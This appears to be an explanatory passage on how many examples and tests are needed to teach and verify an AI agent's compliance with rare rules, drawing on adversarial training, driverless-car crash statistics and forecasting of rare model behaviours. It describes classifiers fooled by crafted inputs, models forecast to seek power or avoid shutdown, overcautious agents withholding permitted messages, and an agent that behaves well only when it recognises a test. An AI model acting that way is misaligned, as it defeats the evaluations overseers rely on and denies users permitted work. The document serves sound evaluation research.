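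For a simulated quadcopter, this method correctly classified 99.2% of test points as safe or unsafe, compared with 94.2% when the starts and goals were random, so it made about a seventh as many errors. The improvement was mostly smaller for a simpler simulated vehicle. With a rectangular obstacle, for example, accuracy rose only from 96.9% to 97.6%.

Qiu and colleagues report accuracy after equal numbers of rounds, so they don't measure how many demonstrations the method saves. If the error from random demonstrations fell as 1/N, matching the quadcopter result would take about seven times as many. The method also requires knowing what the demonstrator is trying to minimise. If a person took a detour to enjoy the view, the method would infer an obstacle that isn't there.

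The office equivalent is to give an employee a request that forwarding would answer unusually well. Raising the temptation from 1/5 to 9/10 cuts the number of clean exposures the agent needs from 14 to two. (Questions don't always help, however. In the worst case for imitation, Rajaraman and colleagues found that they teach a learner no more than ordinary demonstrations do.)

### Making rare cases to order

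If the firm makes up requests from contractors and journalists, it can include an exposure in every one. It then needs 990 made-up cases instead of 198,000 ordinary tasks, provided the made-up cases resemble real ones.

The firm has to correct for the altered mixture of cases when it estimates the overall violation rate. If half the cases in its collection contain an exposure, compared with 1 in 200 at work, each exposure should count as 0.01 of a case and each ordinary task as 1.99 cases. The firm may prefer to leave out these weights when teaching the rule, since they reduce the exposures' share of the average back to 1 in 200.

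A simulator can produce rare cases more systematically. *Specification-Guided Data Aggregation for Semantically Aware Imitation Learning* (Shah, DeCastro and colleagues, 2023) starts with a list of properties a drive can have, such as avoiding collisions and keeping to the speed limit. Two properties divide all drives into four groups, one of which contains drives with a collision but no speeding. The method searches for simulated scenes that fill the groups about equally, without spending too long on groups that are hard to reach. It then collects expert drives in scenes where it predicts that the expert and the learner will fall into different groups.

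At a simulated four-way junction, this method produced more accurate imitations of two expert drivers than other ways of choosing scenes, especially in unlikely situations. But the aim was to copy a driver, mistakes included, so greater accuracy doesn't necessarily mean greater safety. The number of groups also doubles with each property, reaching 1,024 with ten. If nobody at the office firm lists lawsuits as a property, the method won't deliberately look for exposures that involve a lawsuit.

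Adversarial training can be used to find hazards that nobody has listed. People or programs search for cases that the current model gets wrong, and developers train the model on those cases. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a classifier that read three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and had to block the fourth if it introduced an injury to any character.

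The first version of the classifier learned from 166,210 labelled examples, about 10% of them injurious. The researchers then added three sets of examples that had fooled a version of the classifier or came from attempts to fool one. Contractors wrote 1,492 by hand, GPT-3 made 12,514 by paraphrasing earlier examples, and contractors produced another 4,904 with a tool that suggested which words to replace. The researchers removed an equal number of the original examples to keep the total constant.

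| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious sentences missed, out of 2,447 in ordinary test stories | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless sentences blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a miss by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a miss with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Finding misses on purpose became twice as hard, but misses were no rarer in ordinary stories. The test could hardly have detected an improvement there, because there were only two misses to begin with. The miss rate was low from the start largely because the classifier blocked any sentence it rated more than about 0.2% likely to be injurious. Such a strict threshold suits a story generator, which can write another sentence, but an office agent would be much less useful if it withheld a quarter of the messages it was allowed to send.

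The lead author, Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), later said in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that the original announcement had been too positive. A colleague had needed only about 40 minutes to find a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave this continuation a 0.10% chance of being injurious.

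Ziegler attributes the result to the contractors' incentive to write borderline cases. They had to make the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the sentence injurious, so many of their examples only hinted at an injury. The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting the last set, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. Ziegler suspects that the classifier mostly learned to recognise the signs of those tricks. The classifier was also a small model. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it still let through more than 99% of the held-out examples made with the tool, most of which were injurious.

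Ziegler doesn't regard the experiment's shortcomings as evidence that adversarial training can't work. Some later results are more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues made models much more resistant to hostile phrasings by training them on such phrasings, though this may not protect against a new kind of attack.

### Examples that differ in one respect

A near miss is a forbidden case that differs from a permitted one in a single feature. The firm could show the agent an email that sends an invoice to the accountant, then the same email with a customer's complaint attached. If the firm permits the first and forbids the second, the complaint must be the reason.

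In the earlier example of checklists with 20 features, which called for 2,497 random permitted emails, a learner that can have variations labelled needs only 21 examples to learn the rule exactly. It starts with one permitted email and changes one feature at a time. The checklist consists of the features whose change makes the email forbidden.

A teacher who knows the rule can teach it with even fewer examples. Suppose the only requirement is that the email contains no customer's message. One permitted email and its near miss show that this requirement is on the checklist, but they leave 524,288 possible checklists, because any of the other 19 features might be on it too. A second permitted email that differs from the first in all 19 of those features shows that none of them is required. Three examples are enough, as long as the teacher chooses them well and the learner knows that the rule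 is a checklist.

The method becomes less reliable when the rule has exceptions. Suppose there is an exception that lets staff forward customers' messages to the firm's outside lawyer. If the learner starts with the invoice to the accountant, the email is still allowed when the recipient changes to the lawyer, but forbidden when the complaint is added. The learner never sees both changes together, so it misses the exception. Testing every pair of changes would take another 190 examples.

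Real messages are also hard to vary one feature at a time. A customer's complaint differs from a supplier's invoice in tone, length and subject as well as sender. If the firm changes all of these at once, the agent might learn to withhold angry messages. If the firm changes only the sender's name, it may produce messages that no customer would write.

The harmless look-alikes used to correct overcautious language models are similar to near misses, though they don't come in matched pairs. Adding just 100 of them had a large effect, which suggests that cases close to the boundary are valuable, but it doesn't show how many fewer examples would be needed with matched pairs. Ziegler's classifier missed an obvious injury even after training on many borderline ones, which is a reason to include plain violations as well.

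The firm can use the same idea for comparisons. If it wrote 100 pairs of drafts, with exactly one draft in each pair breaking the rule, it would get as many informative comparisons as it could expect from 62,500 random pairs.

### Writing the rule down

If the agent is choosing among 1,000 candidate rules and someone states the right one, it needs no labelled examples, compared with 991 from a random sample. A written prohibition also tells the agent about forbidden conduct, which careful employees never demonstrate. "Never forward a customer's message outside the firm" covers an unlimited number of forbidden examples, so an agent that has seen only permitted conduct no longer has to guess why employees never do this.

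*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) combines a written safety rule with demonstrations of a task. In its example, an underwater robot has to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish without touching coral. The learner turns the demonstrations into an automaton, a diagram of stages and the steps between them. It then merges stages that seem alike, so the automaton can accept sequences of steps that nobody demonstrated.

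The learner generalises through this merging, which could also let the robot cross the coral. Watanabe and colleagues therefore apply the safety rule throughout learning, which guarantees that the finished automaton contains no unsafe sequence. The demonstrations only have to show the task and the demonstrator's preferences. In experiments with several robots, the learned automata never included unsafe behaviour.

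The guarantee assumes that the robot can recognise coral. An office agent would have to recognise a customer's message, even after someone had pasted it into a report. Watanabe and colleagues also note that writing a correct formal rule takes expertise. If the firm forgot to mention its lawyer in the rule, an agent that treated the rule as binding would refuse to forward complaints to the lawyer, however often it saw employees do so.

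Telling a language model the rule in ordinary words can help a great deal. In NormGym, doing this removed about five-sixths of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, though the model still sometimes failed to follow a rule it had been told.

Written instructions can also improve the examples used in training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training on DeepSeek-R1's responses taught Qwen3-14B to resist hostile phrasings only when DeepSeek-R1 had written those responses under stricter instructions. Qwen3-14B still learned from examples, and the instructions affected it only by changing what DeepSeek-R1 wrote. Neither experiment compared a model trained on the text of a rule with one trained on examples alone, so they don't show how many training examples a written rule could replace.

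Stating only part of the rule may save fewer examples than expected. Suppose a sentence rules out 990 of the agent's 1,000 candidates and leaves ten that differ only in their exceptions. By the formula for finite lists, 530 random examples are enough, compared with 991 without the sentence. Most of those 530 are needed to guard against an unlucky sample. If the agent could ask about cases that split the ten candidates evenly, four questions would identify the right one. The firm might therefore do best to write down the main rule and have the agent ask about the exceptions.

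### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent can also start work before it has learned every case, if it asks an employee about each new kind of case it meets. Suppose the office agent's exposures come in a long tail of kinds, as in the earlier example with α = 1. In a million tasks it would meet about 5,000 exposures of about 97 different kinds. If it asked about each kind the first time it came up and remembered the answer, it would need only about 97 questions and never break the rule.

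That calculation assumes that the agent always notices an unfamiliar exposure. If it noticed only 90% of them and broke the rule in 1 in 5 of those it missed, it would break the rule about twice in the million tasks. An agent that never learned the rule would break it 1,000 times.

A learner may need to ask far more questions when every situation is slightly different. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do before each decision. A catastrophe here is any irreversible harm, such as sending an email that can't be recalled. The agent can apply an answer to similar situations, but the risk grows as the situations become less alike.

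They proved that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks the mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Suppose situations lie along a line with 10,000 sections, and one of two actions is right in each section. Knowing the right action in one section doesn't help predict it in the next. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million decisions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it chooses the wrong action about 450,000 times. Even if each wrong action has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one altogether, while the mentor would have been certain to avoid one.

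Learning becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of finite VC dimension and no small range of situations is too likely to come up. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but asks the mentor before taking any action the mentor has never chosen in a similar enough situation. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. As the planned number of decisions, T, grows, both the agent's extra risk of catastrophe relative to the mentor and the share of decisions on which it asks approach zero.

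The number of questions depends on n, the number of quantities needed to describe a situation. The 2024 bound grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of decisions. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) lowered this to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and proved that the agent can also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor. The table applies both formulas to a million decisions, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

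| Quantities that describe a situation | Questions, 2024 bound | Questions, 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 966,000 | 934,000 |

With ten quantities, the better bound still allows a question in more than half of all decisions. With one quantity, the share falls to 1% after about 100 million decisions, and with two, that takes about a trillion. The 2025 paper describes the growth in questions as "only barely sublinear" when n, the number of quantities, is large. The questions have to cover the whole space of situations, and the number of small regions in that space rises exponentially with n.

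These are upper bounds for an agent that starts with no knowledge, so a language model that already has a useful idea of confidentiality might need to ask far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of examples would help considerably. A more serious problem is that their agent must measure perfectly how unfamiliar each situation is. A contractor's request for the background to a complaint may look like any other request for information, and an agent that measures it as familiar won't ask.

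*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes an agent that becomes wary of anything new. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model of the world allows for very large losses. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects them to continue in familiar conditions, so it expects too little gain from an untried scheme to justify risking such a loss. When its predicted reward falls below a threshold, it hands control to a mentor.

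Researchers have proved that an ideal agent with mentors never causes a simply describable event by its own choices before a mentor has caused it. For example, if no mentor has forwarded a customer's message outside the firm, the agent won't either, provided that event is simple enough to describe. Once a mentor has done so, this protection no longer applies. The proof is also about an agent that no computer could run exactly.

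This agent also needs a lot of supervision. To learn what its mentors know, it hands them control at random, with a probability of t^(−1/3) at step t. By the millionth step, this probability has fallen to 1%. But each handover lasts about 23 steps if the agent gives each future step 10% less weight than the one before, so mentors are still in control about a fifth of the time.

When no mentor is available, an agent can abstain. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent whose existing policy works in familiar situations. In each new situation, the agent can follow that policy or do nothing, which is always safe. Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that tries its policy at the first opportunity, however strange the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. Their cautious algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar cases, and stops acting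 in parts of that region where the results show its policy does harm. Its average loss per decision approaches zero if the situations keep coming from the same source, but the experience it needs grows exponentially with n.

Caution doesn't help if every situation is very unfamiliar. The policy might then be always useful or always disastrous, and the agent can't find out which without risking the disaster. It learns nothing by doing nothing, but it can learn by asking a mentor. An office agent that silently withholds every unfamiliar kind of message will therefore keep withholding acceptable ones until an employee notices and corrects it.

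## How many tests show that a rule has been learned

A firm that writes its rule down may need no examples to teach it, but it still has to check whether the agent obeys. The simplest way is to put the agent in situations where it could break the rule and count the violations. The number of tests needed depends on how low a violation rate the firm wants to confirm, regardless of how quickly the agent learned.

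### The rule of three

Suppose the office agent gets through n exposures without forwarding a customer's message. A short calculation gives the highest violation rate, v, that is still plausible:

1. If the exposures are independent, an agent with violation rate v has a clean record after n of them with probability (1 − v)^n.
2. When v is small, this is close to e^(−nv).
3. It equals 5% when nv = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3.
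4. An agent with a violation rate above 3/n therefore has less than a 5% chance of a clean record.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean exposures, the violation rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For a bound of 1%, the exact formula in step 1 gives 299 clean exposures. Unless the firm uses made-up tasks, it needs about 59,800 ordinary tasks to collect them at one exposure per 200 tasks. That takes 299 days at 200 tasks a day.

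The firm would learn very little from testing the agent on 299 ordinary tasks instead. An agent that forwards the message at every opportunity would pass 22% of the time, because the tasks might not include an opportunity. An agent that has never learned the rule would pass 74% of the time.

The 95% is the chance that the test catches an agent with a 1% violation rate, not the chance that an agent that passes has a lower rate. Suppose nine out of ten agents the firm tests have a violation rate of 1%, and the tenth never breaks the rule. About 31% of the agents that get through 299 exposures without a violation will have the 1% rate, because so many of the agents tested had it.

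Bounding the violation rate at 0.1% takes 2,995 tests without a violation, and bounding it at 0.01% takes 29,956. Error can fall exponentially during learning, but a tester who only counts violations still needs about ten times as many tests to show a rate ten times lower.

An agent that never sends anything will pass any number of these tests, so the firm also has to test for false prohibitions. Another 299 permitted cases are enough for a 1% bound on the rate of false prohibitions if the agent allows every one. These cases are easy to find because most of the agent's work is permitted.

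### When a test finds a violation

After one violation, the violation rate may still be below 1%, but the firm needs more tests to show it. If the violation rate is v, the chance of at most one violation in n exposures is (1 − v)^n + nv(1 − v)^(n−1). For v = 1%, this falls below 5% at 473 exposures.

| Violations allowed | Exposures for a 1% bound | Ordinary tasks | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
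|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 59,800 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 94,600 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 125,600 | 97% |

The last column gives a reason to plan a longer test from the start. A test that allows no violations rejects about a quarter of agents that break the rule only a tenth as often as the firm permits.

The firm has to choose the number of exposures before it sees any results. If it plans 299 and extends the test to 473 only when it finds a violation, an agent with a violation rate of 1% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because the extension gives it a second chance.

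Repairing the agent after a violation causes a similar problem. The repaired agent is a new one, so its count should start again from zero. If the firm tests ten successive versions on 299 exposures each, and none of the repairs changes the 1% violation rate, there is still a 40% chance that at least one version passes.

### How far a driverless car must drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same calculation to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

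Stronger claims take much longer to establish. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing it with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success would take more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Less serious events are easier to study because they are more common. For reported injuries, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

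Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't show self-driving cars are safe by test driving alone before selling them, and recommended adding methods such as simulation and pilot studies.

### What driverless fleets have recorded

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, close to the 275 million in the calculation. But the 275 million applies only to a record without deaths. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas that August. Waymo's statistics include crashes regardless of fault, and a single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

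The company says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes. It reports about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, and estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas.

Rarer kinds of crash take more miles to assess. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) divided crashes into eleven types after 56.7 million miles. Even with the larger 2026 total, some types remain too rare for a conclusion. Waymo had 12 intersection crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 241 for human drivers, which is clearly an improvement. It had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 13, and that difference could be chance.

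Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, read reports of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 for *Rise of the machines* and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same cities (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

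None of the 64 crashes was fatal, but that is weak evidence about the risk of death. Human drivers in the study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, with about a 1 in 3 chance of none.

The study relied on mileage data that Waymo supplied, and excluded motorways because the driverless cars didn't use them at the time. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people who could be injured. Teoh and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to new places or to other companies, most of which publish little or no mileage data.

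Waymo also combines the miles driven by all versions of its software. This makes the average more precise, but the average may not describe the newest version. An office firm would have the same problem if it replaced its agent's language model every few months but kept adding to the old count of clean exposures.

A good crash record can also hide a rule that the cars often break. Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but most cars that fail to stop don't hit anyone. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the American road safety regulator began investigating in November 2026 whether a software update had stopped Waymo's cars from passing such buses. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the update, and Waymo had reported no collisions. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*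 (Miller, June 2026) describes another recall, after some of the cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. To measure how well a car follows either rule, a tester has to count its encounters with stopped school buses or closed ramps, not its miles.

### Testing the dangerous cases more often

A firm can get more from each test if it knows roughly where violations are likely. Importance sampling is a method that tests the dangerous cases more often than they occur, then weights each violation to correct for the altered mixture, as with made-up training cases:

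weight = (share of real exposures of this kind) / (share of tests of this kind)

The estimated violation rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests.

Suppose 1 exposure in 100 comes with an urgent deadline, and the firm suspects that the agent breaks the rule under pressure. It runs 1,000 tests, half of them urgent. Each violation in an urgent test has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each violation in the other tests a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the agent forwards the message in 100 of the 500 urgent tests and in none of the others, the estimated violation rate is 100 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.2%.

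If the agent never breaks the rule without a deadline, the margin of error on this estimate is about 0.04 percentage points. A random sample would need about 55,000 exposures to be as precise. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten urgent exposures and two violations, too few for a precise estimate.

That saving depends on the firm correctly identifying which cases are risky. By the rule of three, 500 clean tests show only that the violation rate in cases without a deadline is below 0.6%. Since these cases make up 99% of exposures, the total rate could be about 0.8%, four times the estimate. A single violation in those 500 tests would double the estimate to 0.4%.

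The correction also requires the firm to know how common each kind of exposure is in real work, and to test every kind that could lead to a violation. If it never tests requests from journalists, weighting the other results cannot correct for the omission.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

A test usually records only whether the agent broke the rule, but an agent that behaved well may have come close to breaking it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this extra information to predict failures that haven't yet happened. They measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model will show the unwanted behaviour if someone sends it that query. The method works as follows:

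1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of every query in the test set, for example by running each query many times.
2. Take the ten highest values and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Plot each score against the logarithm of its rarity. The highest of 1,000 queries, for instance, has a rarity of about 1 in 1,000.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to predict the highest probability among a much larger number of queries.

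The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, under which −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose the most dangerous of 100 exposures makes the office agent forward the message 1 time in a million, and the most dangerous of 1,000 does so 1 time in 1,000. If p is the probability of forwarding, −ln p has halved, from 13.8 to 6.9. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in exposures, the forecast is as follows.

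| Number of exposures | Chance of a violation at the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 18% |

If the firm ran each of the 1,000 exposures once, it would almost certainly find no violations. By extrapolation, a larger number of exposures will probably include some at which the agent often breaks the rule.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, mostly with queries asking how to make dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest among 90,000. Some misses were much larger, since the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50.

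The method underestimated the danger in 34% of forecasts. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the probabilities instead of only the ten highest, underestimated it in 72%. The gap was wider when the researchers predicted how often a query would exceed a given level of danger. The first method was typically wrong by a factor of 6 or 7, and the simpler one by a factor of 2,000 or more.

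Another test used multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, and varied the instructions that set up the model's job. When no instructions in the test set had made the model favour the bad answer, forecasts of the highest probability of that answer were off by 14 percentage points on average. The answer a model chooses from a list may be a poor guide to what an agent does in an open-ended task.

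All these forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones, and that the ten worst queries already show the pattern that more extreme ones will follow. A different test set can give quite a different line. The researchers forecast for at most about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, whereas widely used models receive billions.

The amount of compute needed is another difficulty. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model, which takes little compute. An office agent could forward a message in many different words and steps, so the firm would have to run each exposure repeatedly, and would need about a million runs to observe a 1-in-a-million violation. Jones and colleagues suggest dropping queries that are unlikely to be among the worst, or using importance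 sampling to estimate small probabilities from fewer runs.

### When a clean record misleads

The rule of three assumes that tests are independent, but made-up tests often resemble one another. Suppose the firm writes 30 requests and produces ten variations of each by changing names and dates. If the agent treats all ten variations of a request alike, the 300 tests provide no more evidence than 30. Passing all 300 then shows only that the violation rate is below 9.5%, not 1%.

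The calculation works even when the exposures differ from one another, as long as the firm draws them at random from its real work. The bound then covers rare kinds that never appeared in the test, because they are too rare to add much to the violation rate. If someone makes up the tests instead, the bound doesn't cover kinds of exposure they didn't think of.

Real work may also change after the test. If no kind of exposure becomes more than ten times as common as it was in the test, the violation rate can rise at most tenfold, so a 1% bound becomes a 10% bound. The test gives no bound for kinds of exposure it could never have included. People who want the agent to break the rule make this worse, because they can keep rewording a request until one version works. Jones and colleagues leave such adaptive attackers out of their forecasts.

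A language model may also recognise that it is being tested, perhaps because the contractor in the request doesn't exist or the inbox is unusually tidy. Suppose an agent always obeys the rule when it recognises a test, but breaks it 1 time in 5 when it doesn't. If it recognises 90% of tests, it has a 0.2% chance of getting through 299 tests without a violation. If it recognises 99%, the chance is 55%. If it recognises all of them, it will never break the rule in a test, however many are run.

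Replaying real requests from the archive makes tests harder for the agent to recognise. The firm can also keep checking a random sample of exposures after the agent starts work, and compare the violation rate with the rate in the tests. These checks measure how the agent behaves in real work, but a violation there can leak real information unless an employee reviews each message before it goes out.
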